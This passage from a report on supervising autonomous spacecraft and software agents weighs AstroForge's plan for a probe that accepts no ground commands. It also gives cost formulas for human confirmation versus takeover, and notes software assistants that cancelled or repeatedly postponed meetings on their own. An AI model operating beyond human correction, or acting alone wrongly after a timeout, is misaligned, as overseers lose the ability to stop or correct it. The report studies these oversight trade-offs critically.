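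If IM-3 launches on that schedule, DeepSpace-2 will reach its asteroid between June 2027 and January 2028. Autonomy-1 could fly first, in which case Solo would take full control before finishing, or even starting, its rehearsal. AstroForge would be relying on luck, such as a delay to Nova, to restore the intended order.

Deep Space 1's managers also dropped an early test, but their operators could still stop Remote Agent. AstroForge needs the earlier test more because its plan gives operators no way to intervene.

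### Which rules apply

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorise the space activities of private companies and to keep them under "continuing supervision". The article binds the United States, which must supervise AstroForge, but it does not directly require the company to keep a command link. Eurasia Review points out that the article neither prescribes a design for autonomous spacecraft nor requires continuous control from Earth.

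A government can supervise by examining the design, attaching conditions to a licence and reading the telemetry. States have also long accepted satellites that nobody can command. NASA's LAGEOS, launched in 1976, is a metal ball covered in reflectors, with no electronics. But LAGEOS, unlike Solo, makes no decisions. If telemetry showed Solo doing something dangerous, regulators could order AstroForge to stop it, but the company couldn't. The treaty probably allows the mission, but "supervision" describes it poorly.

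The radio rules are a more concrete obstacle. The International Telecommunication Union's Radio Regulations, which bind its member states, require spacecraft to have devices that can immediately stop their transmissions on command whenever the regulations call for it, so that a transmitter that interferes with others can be silenced. Without a command receiver, Autonomy-1 would not meet the plain wording of this rule. National authorities apply the regulations through licences, and a spacecraft needs one even if it only transmits.

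US rules may allow a spacecraft that takes no commands. The FCC's satellite rules have long listed battery life and timers, as well as ground commands, among the acceptable ways to ensure that a satellite stops transmitting. A timer guarantees that the signal will eventually end, but can't end it when another user complains. The licensing authority would decide whether a timer is enough. AstroForge announced in October 2024 that the FCC had approved the first commercial licence for deep-space radio frequencies, but that doesn't settle the terms for an experiment in Earth orbit. A receiver that could only switch off the transmitter would satisfy the international rule and leave Solo in charge of everything else.

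The European operability standard would be much harder to satisfy. ECSS defines onboard autonomy as managing without the ground "for a given period of time", so it assumes that operators will return. It also defines essential telecommands, which reach the equipment without passing through the onboard software. On a spacecraft that has them, operators can get past a program that has stalled or gone wrong. Several other requirements depend on an uplink too:

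| ECSS requirement | A spacecraft that only transmits |
|---|---|
| Telemetry reports what the autonomous functions have done | Can comply |
| Operators can update by command every setting used for autonomous operation | Cannot comply |
| Operators can request the raw data behind processed measurements | Cannot comply, though it could send the data unasked |
| Operators can choose which units serve as main and backup equipment | Cannot comply |
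| In safe mode, operators can communicate with the spacecraft and carry out the recovery | Cannot comply |
| The spacecraft can shut down completely at the end of its life | Could comply with a timer or a fixed rule |

ECSS recommends separate "arm" and "fire" steps for critical functions, but these would also lose much of their value, because a single wrong decision by Solo could trigger both. They would work better if the flight software required independent evidence for the "fire" step, such as a sensor reading that Solo doesn't control.

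The ECSS requirements bind AstroForge only if a contract adopts the standard. NASA's rule that a crew must be able to take manual control does not apply, since nobody will be aboard. The ECSS requirements are still useful as a list of what the company would give up. Even at E4, the highest European level of autonomy, the spacecraft works towards goals that it receives.

### Authority fixed before launch

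The analysis in Eurasia Review starts from the same premise as AstroForge, that a mission can't count on Earth to approve every important step, but proposes a different remedy. Before launch, people would specify where a spacecraft may go, what kinds of action it may take, which reserves it must protect, how it may recover from a fault and which decisions need new approval. When contact resumed, the operators would reconcile their records with the spacecraft's before any important new command took effect.

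AstroForge could fix most of this for Autonomy-1, but a spacecraft that takes no commands cannot get new approval. Every decision that people would normally reserve for themselves must therefore be either permitted or forbidden for the whole mission. For example, if Solo may never use the emergency battery reserve, the spacecraft could fail with usable energy left, but if Solo may use it freely, that energy is no longer held back for emergencies.

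The proposal treats the return of contact as itself a danger, because a command that was correct when an operator sent it may be wrong by the time it arrives. The spacecraft may have moved, spent fuel or changed its settings since then. The Bundle Protocol, an internet standard for networks with long delays, can store a message and discard it after a set time, but it can't check whether a message that arrives in time is still appropriate. Autonomy-1 avoids this problem because it receives no commands.

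It could also provide the record that the proposal calls for, which links each autonomous choice to the rule, sensor data, software version and resources behind it. A one-way link makes this harder because operators can't request a lost message again, so the spacecraft would have to send each message more than once. If one message in ten failed to arrive and the failures were independent, sending each three times would reduce the loss to one in a thousand. But if the receiving station were out of order for the whole pass, all three copies would be lost.

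Even a complete record would not help Autonomy-1. If engineers learned from the record that Solo had made a mistake, they could correct Solo only for the next spacecraft. That is acceptable in an experiment, but a company that had sent a mining craft to an asteroid would want to save that craft.

### The case for trying it

A small uncrewed spacecraft may be a reasonable way to test whether people can leave a mission alone. Odin cost about $3.5 million, while *Odin't* puts the cost of NASA's Lunar Trailblazer, a comparable spacecraft, at about $95 million. AstroForge could build 27 Odins for that price, excluding launch costs. If each had a one in ten chance of success, and the failures were independent, at least one would succeed about 94 percent of the time. But a single design fault could ruin them all, so the company has to learn why each one failed. Spending more doesn't guarantee success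 either. NASA lost contact with Lunar Trailblazer, which flew on the same rocket as Odin, within about a day.

Removing commands also prevents some failures. Without a command receiver, Autonomy-1 can't be hacked through one or sent a mistaken command. The Soviet Union lost its Mars probe Phobos 1 in 1988 because of an error in commands sent from the ground. But nobody could attempt a remote repair on Autonomy-1 like the one that saved the Spirit rover.

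The experiment could also show whether a spacecraft recovers from faults when nobody can step in. Under ordinary supervision, operators usually step in when something looks wrong, so they never find out whether the machine would have recovered. Solo would have to deal with every fault to the end, and a shadow test can't show how that would turn out.

A mistake could harm others besides AstroForge. NASA could lose the observations from COMPASS, though it can accept that risk knowingly. Owners of other satellites have not agreed to the risk of a collision, and without an uplink, Autonomy-1 could not receive the collision warnings that even Starlink's satellites rely on.

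Other operators could avoid the spacecraft as they avoid a dead satellite, provided it stayed on a predictable path. That becomes much harder if it has thrusters that Solo can fire at any time, since not even AstroForge would know its next move. Solo could broadcast each planned burn a day ahead and then keep to it, as NASA does in its agreement with SpaceX. A low orbit would limit how long any danger lasted, because air drag would soon bring the spacecraft down.

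Fitting a receiver would reduce the risk further with little effect on the experiment. It could accept just a few commands, such as stopping the transmitter or cancelling a burn, and AstroForge could announce before launch when it would use them. If it never used them, the company could publish its empty transmission log as evidence that Autonomy-1 had completed its mission without a command from the ground.

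## Matching supervision to the action

In the cases so far, people supervised machines in different ways, and the machines had very different amounts of time and room for error:

| Case | Form of supervision | Time to harm | Safe waiting state | Cost of a mistake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 | Takeover | Many hours | Yes, standby | Here, a slightly wrong course | Operators stopped it in time |
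| Starliner, 2019 | Takeover | Too short once the burn was missed | A safe orbit, but no way to save the docking | The docking | Capsule survived but did not dock |
| InnoCube, December 2025 | Preset limits | Seconds | Yes, idling | A small test satellite | All 13 manoeuvres settled |
| AI-planned Mars drives | Confirmation | Shorter than the signal delay | Yes, parked | Possibly the rover | Two drives completed, after human edits |
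| Waymo in the power cut | Confirmation on request | Minutes, if an ambulance is waiting | Only outside the traffic lane | Blocked roads and delayed emergency crews | Requests piled up and cars blocked streets |
| AEGIS | Low-penalty operation | Hardly matters | Yes | One poor laser target | Preferred material in more than 86% of choices |
| Starlink | Preset limits | Usually hours | No, waiting keeps it on course | Fuel for a needless move, a collision for a missed one | 22 failures to reduce risk as intended, against 207,152 manoeuvres |
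| OSIRIS-REx | Approval beforehand, then preset limits | Shorter than the signal delay | No, but it could back away | Possibly the mission | Sample collected |
| Schiaparelli | Preset rules | About two minutes | No | The lander | Crashed |
| Autonomy-1 | None after separation | Depends on the fault | Not published | The spacecraft, perhaps another satellite | Launch due in early 2027 |

Distance explains few of these outcomes. Takeover worked in deep space and confirmation worked on Mars, but both failed much closer to their operators, takeover in low orbit and confirmation in San Francisco.

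Ten cases can't show which form of supervision is safest, because engineers usually chose the form to suit the task, and the tasks differ too much to compare success rates fairly. Deciding how much supervision is worthwhile also requires a calculation.

### What supervision costs and what it saves

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong and L the loss if it is, in dollars or any other unit. An unsupervised machine then causes an average loss of pL per action.

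With confirmation, a reviewer catches a wrong action with chance d. Asking costs c, which covers the delay and the reviewer's time. The reviewer also has a chance r of rejecting a good action, which wastes its value V. The average cost becomes

p(1 − d)L + c + (1 − p)rV

so confirmation pays when

pdL > c + (1 − p)rV

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the burden of asking. If the reviewer approves everything, d is zero, and asking adds that burden without preventing any loss.

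With takeover, let m be the chance that an operator notices the problem and q the chance that an operator who has noticed it can act in time. The average cost is then

p(1 − mq)L + staffing

Since m and q multiply, alertness can't make up for a lack of time. An operator who notices 90 percent of problems but can act in time on only 10 percent of those prevents 9 percent of the losses.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used similar reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. Their method requires the probability of a failure, the rates at which each would miss failures or raise false alarms, the penalties for wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones.

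Whether a person or an automatic monitor is the better supervisor can depend on how rare failures are. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a missed failure and 100 for a false alarm. A person misses 5 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of normal cases, while a monitor misses 20 percent of failures but raises a false alarm in only 0.1 percent of normal cases. If one case in 20 is a failure, the average penalty per case is about 30 for the person and 100 for the monitor. If only one case in 1,000 is a failure, it is about 5.5 for the person and 2.1 for the monitor. The monitor still misses four times as many failures, but failures are now so rare that the person's false alarms add more to the penalty than the monitor's extra misses.

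### A rock, a drive and a final descent

Three invented examples show how much the best supervision depends on the action. In the first, a rover choosing a rock for its laser chooses badly one time in ten (p = 0.1), and a bad choice loses one unit of value (L = 1). A reviewer would catch 80 percent of the bad choices (d = 0.8), but asking for review loses five units (c = 5). Review would prevent an average loss of only 0.08, or 0.1 if the reviewer were perfect, so the rover should choose alone.

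In the second, an AI model drafts a drive. Only 2 percent of its routes are seriously wrong (p = 0.02), but a wrong one costs 10,000. The reviewer again catches 80 percent. Asking costs 20, and the reviewer rejects 5 percent of good routes, each worth 100:

- loss prevented: 0.02 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 160
- price of asking: 20 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 100 = 24.9

Confirmation is clearly worthwhile here, even though the route planner makes mistakes less often than the machine that chooses rocks. It would still be worthwhile if the reviewer caught only 13 percent of the bad routes, but not if the planner improved so much that fewer than about one route in 320 was bad.

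The third example is a lander on its final descent, with a 10 percent chance of an error that would cause a loss of 100,000. No command can arrive in time, so q = 0, and the expected loss stays at 10,000 however many operators watch. Requiring confirmation doesn't help either. If waiting for an answer would destroy the lander, then c is at least L, but the reviewer can reduce the expected loss by at most pL.

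An automatic abort can do part of the reviewer's job without the delay. Suppose it catches half of the bad approaches and wrongly breaks off 2 percent of the good ones, and each abandoned attempt costs 5,000. On average, it would prevent a loss of 5,000 per approach and add about 340 in abandoned attempts. But this only works for a spacecraft that can climb away, as OSIRIS-REx could. For a lander under a parachute, the money is better spent before the descent on making the error less likely.

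### Time to criticality

Engineers can check whether takeover is possible at all before they estimate any costs. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee and colleagues, 2018) did this for a spacecraft that would wait in Mars orbit while its crew worked on the surface. It defined time to criticality as the time from the first sign of a problem until the problem critically affects operations, if no person responds. That may happen before any damage becomes permanent, so the measure is somewhat stricter than time to harm.

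For two to three weeks of the mission, the Sun would block most communication with Earth. The crew on Mars could then operate the spacecraft, but only when its orbit allowed contact. NASA's study therefore required every subsystem to have a time to criticality of several hours or more, longer than the longest break in contact with the crew.

The study compared that requirement with current practice on the International Space Station. The electronics that control the station, for example, have a time to criticality of minutes in normal operation and seconds after some faults. The engineers wanted months in both cases for the Mars spacecraft. Better hardware, automatic responses to faults, and shutting down part of a system to protect the rest can all lengthen the time.

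A threshold like this is easier to apply than a cost formula because it requires no estimate of p or L, but it can't show whether supervision is worthwhile. For example, an operator might have months to respond to a fault in a reading lamp, and the fault might still not justify anyone's attention.

### When to stop waiting for an answer

The downside of asking a person usually depends on how long the answer takes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, learned this from Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that arranged meetings and meals for a research group at the University of Southern California. An assistant could either decide for itself whether its user would make a meeting or ask the user.

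In an early version, an assistant that had asked a question waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no news. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided by itself. This ended the waiting but left decisions to software that wasn't fit to make them. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

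The researchers replaced the fixed rule with a planned sequence, such as asking the user, delaying the meeting to gain time, and deciding alone only if no answer came. In outline, they valued each sequence by adding up, over every possible moment of reply,

chance of a reply at that moment × (quality of the decision − cost of waiting until then)

The machine should take the decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of using the person's judgement instead of its own. Users took about five minutes to answer an assistant when they were at their desks and an hour when they were on a handheld device. If each minute of waiting loses one unit of value and the user's decision is worth 20 units more than the assistant's, the assistant should ask a user at a desk and decide alone for one on a handheld device.

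If a reply is equally likely in every minute and each minute of delay does the same harm, the expected remaining wait stays the same. If asking was the right choice, the machine should then keep waiting, however long it has already waited. Giving up makes sense when delay becomes more harmful or when the lack of a reply suggests that none is coming. Both were true for the taxis in San Francisco's power cut.

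A machine can also gain time before it asks, as a spacecraft does by entering safe mode. Scerri and colleagues calculated that this helps most when the chance of a prompt reply is neither very high nor very low. The extra time makes no difference if the person is about to answer anyway or will never answer.

The improved assistants made thousands of these decisions over several months, and the researchers report that the decisions were consistently sensible. But rescheduling a seminar is a low-stakes test. The researchers also let users forbid particular actions, which would matter more where a mistake could do serious harm.

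### What the estimates can hide

Nobody knows p precisely for a new machine. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one route in 320 was bad, engineers would need about 960 unedited routes in a row without a serious error. But the choice often doesn't depend on knowing p exactly. In the invented examples, human approval is worthwhile for drives whenever the error rate is above one in 320, and isn't worthwhile for rocks at any error rate.

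Errors that the machine and the reviewer share are harder to deal with. If 2 percent of routes are bad and the reviewer catches 80 percent of those, 0.4 percent of all routes are bad and get through. But suppose half of the bad routes cross soft ground that neither the planner nor the reviewer can see. The reviewer then catches only 40 percent of the bad routes, and three times as many get through. A second reviewer with the same pictures would raise the share caught only to 48 percent. A sensor that measured ground firmness could do far more.

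*Systems with Human Monitors* analyses a person and an automatic alarm that watch partly overlapping evidence. It concludes that the best setting for the alarm alone is not the best for the two together. Engineers should therefore test the pair and not just the alarm.

The reviewer's catch rate also depends on how much there is to review. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review can get worse when requests for approval become too frequent or rushed. Suppose a team reviews ten drives a month and catches 80 percent of the bad ones, which prevents an average loss of 1,600. Then it also has to approve 90 rock choices, and its catch rate falls to 40 percent. The additional approvals have made the mission less safe, because the team now prevents a loss of only 800 on the drives and less than 4 on the rocks.

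Approval rules therefore need to account for how often each decision comes up. If a machine needs a one-minute check 500 times a day, the checks take more than eight hours. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) proposes a formula that multiplies the extra burden of asking a person by the expected number of times a task will reach each decision requiring approval, then adds a penalty for the machine's own errors.

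Managers can estimate d by planting wrong proposals, a test that *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends. For takeover, the paper recommends timing how long people need to acknowledge a problem and gain competent control, and recording what the machine does in the meantime, which helps estimate q.

A mistake can also lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in a formula for the average cost per action:

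review cost × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions that run without review, h is the expected harm from one of them and β is how strongly errors spread. If h is a third of the review cost, the cheapest policy in its example is to review about a fifth of actions, which implies a β of about 1.3. This is a conceptual model, and nobody has estimated β from data. It also assumes that review catches every error. With the figures for choosing rocks, reviewing even a few choices would pay only if β were above 24.5, so letting a rover pick its own rocks still seems sensible.

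Averages are also a poor guide to irreversible losses. A 1 percent chance of losing 10,000 has the same average loss as a sure loss of 100. A company with thousands of taxis may lose close to the average over a year, but a team with one rover either loses it or keeps it. Such a team might prefer to limit the total risk. If it accepts a 5 percent chance of losing the rover over 500 drives, each drive can carry a risk of only about one in 10,000. OSIRIS-REx's planners took this approach when they capped the chance of unsafe contact at 0.5 percent.

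Irreversible actions also need approval before the system commits to them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a machine that asks after committing itself is only notifying people. A spacecraft may be committed well before the visible event. For example, the burn that puts a probe on a collision course with a planet may be the last chance to decide against landing.

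### The case for keeping people in charge

The cost model supports the sceptics who point to Cassini's success under ground control. Losing a deep-space mission makes L enormous, nobody knows p for software that has never flown, and c is small while the spacecraft is on a safe path. Under those conditions, confirmation is nearly always the better choice.

But a spacecraft that enters safe mode and waits for help may stay safe and still fall behind schedule by much longer than it waits. Nesnas and colleagues give the example of Dawn, a spacecraft with low-thrust electric propulsion. It missed four days of thrust and reached its orbit around the dwarf planet Ceres 26 days late.

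In one study, a rover that worked towards the goals of a whole campaign, instead of following a list of activities, needed 80 percent fewer Martian days to finish and surveyed 267 percent more locations a week. At that pace, it would survey more locations in total even if the extra autonomy cut its life to a third. That trade would make sense for a lander that will freeze within weeks anyway, but not for scientists who want to observe seasonal change.

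Mission planners sometimes reduce their scientific goals or avoid a difficult site so that the spacecraft won't need much autonomy. If the mission succeeds, the record of past missions also omits the science it gave up. This omission weakens the sceptics' evidence, but it doesn't show that a more autonomous mission would have succeeded.

The sceptics are still right about many flybys and orbiters. For less predictable work, Nesnas and colleagues propose testing a small, fairly cheap spacecraft that would travel to a near-Earth asteroid and land by itself. Operators would set its goals and monitor it, and the weak gravity would let it abort a landing and try again. This is a sensible way to learn about p while L is still small.

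### Cost, trust and the feeling of control

People in the industry consider more than safety when they choose a form of supervision. In *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams report interviews from November 2023 with five space-robotics professionals, each from a different company. Most were engineers who had moved into management, and one had operated spacecraft.

They disagreed about whether autonomy saves money. One complained that with autonomy "you're spending $100 to save a nickel" and called people the cheapest computers available. Another objected to hiring and training staff for interventions that would rarely happen. Either can be right, depending on the number of missions. Software that costs $2 million to develop and saves $500,000 in staff costs on each flight breaks even on the fourth. A company building a single spacecraft would lose $1.5 million on it.

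They also disagreed about trust. Some trusted the machine more than the operator, and one worried about people "grabbing the stick and going haywire" and burning all the propellant. But the same person thought many in the industry had a false sense of security about autonomy.

One company let people abort its spacecraft's operations so that they would trust the system more, even though an abort at the wrong moment could increase the danger. The formula for takeover leaves out this kind of harm. Suppose an operation has a one in 1,000 chance of a fault that would cause a loss of 10,000. An abort button that prevents half of those losses reduces the average loss by 5. But if there is also a one in 1,000 chance that someone aborts a healthy operation and causes the same loss, the button adds about 10 to the average loss and makes the operation more dangerous overall.

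Another interviewee had given astronauts tasks that the machine didn't need them to do, so that they would feel involved in a long mission. This may be worthwhile if the tasks are harmless, since a bored crew can lose skill and attention. Smith and colleagues go further and conclude that cost and human factors should take precedence even where human involvement adds risk to the mission. That is hard to justify for an action that could destroy a spacecraft. They also recommend a display that explains the machine's decisions, which could build trust without letting anyone trigger a dangerous action.

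Five interviews can reveal reasons that engineers might leave out of a design document, but they can't show how common those reasons are. One researcher sorted the answers into themes, and the paper acknowledges that more operators' views are needed. Managers may well see an operator as an expense or a source of error, while operators would describe disasters they had prevented.

### Choosing for each action

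*Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, by NASA engineers Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, describes a questionnaire for designers of a crewed spacecraft. For each function, the answers give one limit on autonomy based on trust and another based on costs and benefits, and the designers use the lower of the two. If the trust limit is lower, they can raise it with tests and training before they automate further.

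The method usefully treats each function separately and distinguishes between observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. In the AI-planned Mars drives, for example, Claude interpreted the pictures and proposed a route, people decided, and the rover acted. But Proud and colleagues had not yet calibrated the scores, which could only rank functions against one another. Using the lower limit also gives little protection if people trust a machine too much.

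A simpler procedure is to ask these questions about each action, in this order:

1. How bad could a mistake be, including for other people? If the loss is small and won't add up, the machine can act alone.
2. Could an operator respond before the harm, even during the longest gap in contact? If not, takeover won't help.
3. Can the machine wait safely, and does a reviewer have evidence that the machine lacks? If so, the cost formula shows whether confirmation is worthwhile.
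4. If the machine can neither wait nor get help, can people approve a plan in advance, set limits and rehearse?
5. Is the remaining risk acceptable? If not, the mission needs a different plan.

The answers differ even within one mission. Perseverance combines several forms of supervision:

| Action | Supervision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Landing on Mars | A plan and limits fixed beforehand | No command from Earth could arrive in time |
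| Choosing a route | Confirmation | The rover can stay parked, and a bad route could trap it |
| Steering around rocks | Preset limits on zones, slopes and slip | Asking at every rock would take far too long |
| Choosing a rock for the laser | Low-penalty operation | A poor choice wastes one observation |
| Firing the laser | Preset limits on where it may point | A badly aimed shot could damage the rover |

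Choosing a rock and firing the laser at it are parts of the same observation, but they need different safeguards because a bad shot can do far more harm than a poor choice of rock. The rover would lose the hours after a drive that AEGIS was designed to use if people had to approve both steps. With no limits on either step, a setting that favors pale rocks, though harmless in itself, could lead the rover to point the laser at its own arm.

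The right form of supervision for an action can also change during a mission. A rover with a healthy battery can wait a day for someone to approve its next drive. If its heater fails and it has only a few hours to reach sunlight, waiting becomes more dangerous than driving. Its operators must have decided beforehand how far it may drive without approval.
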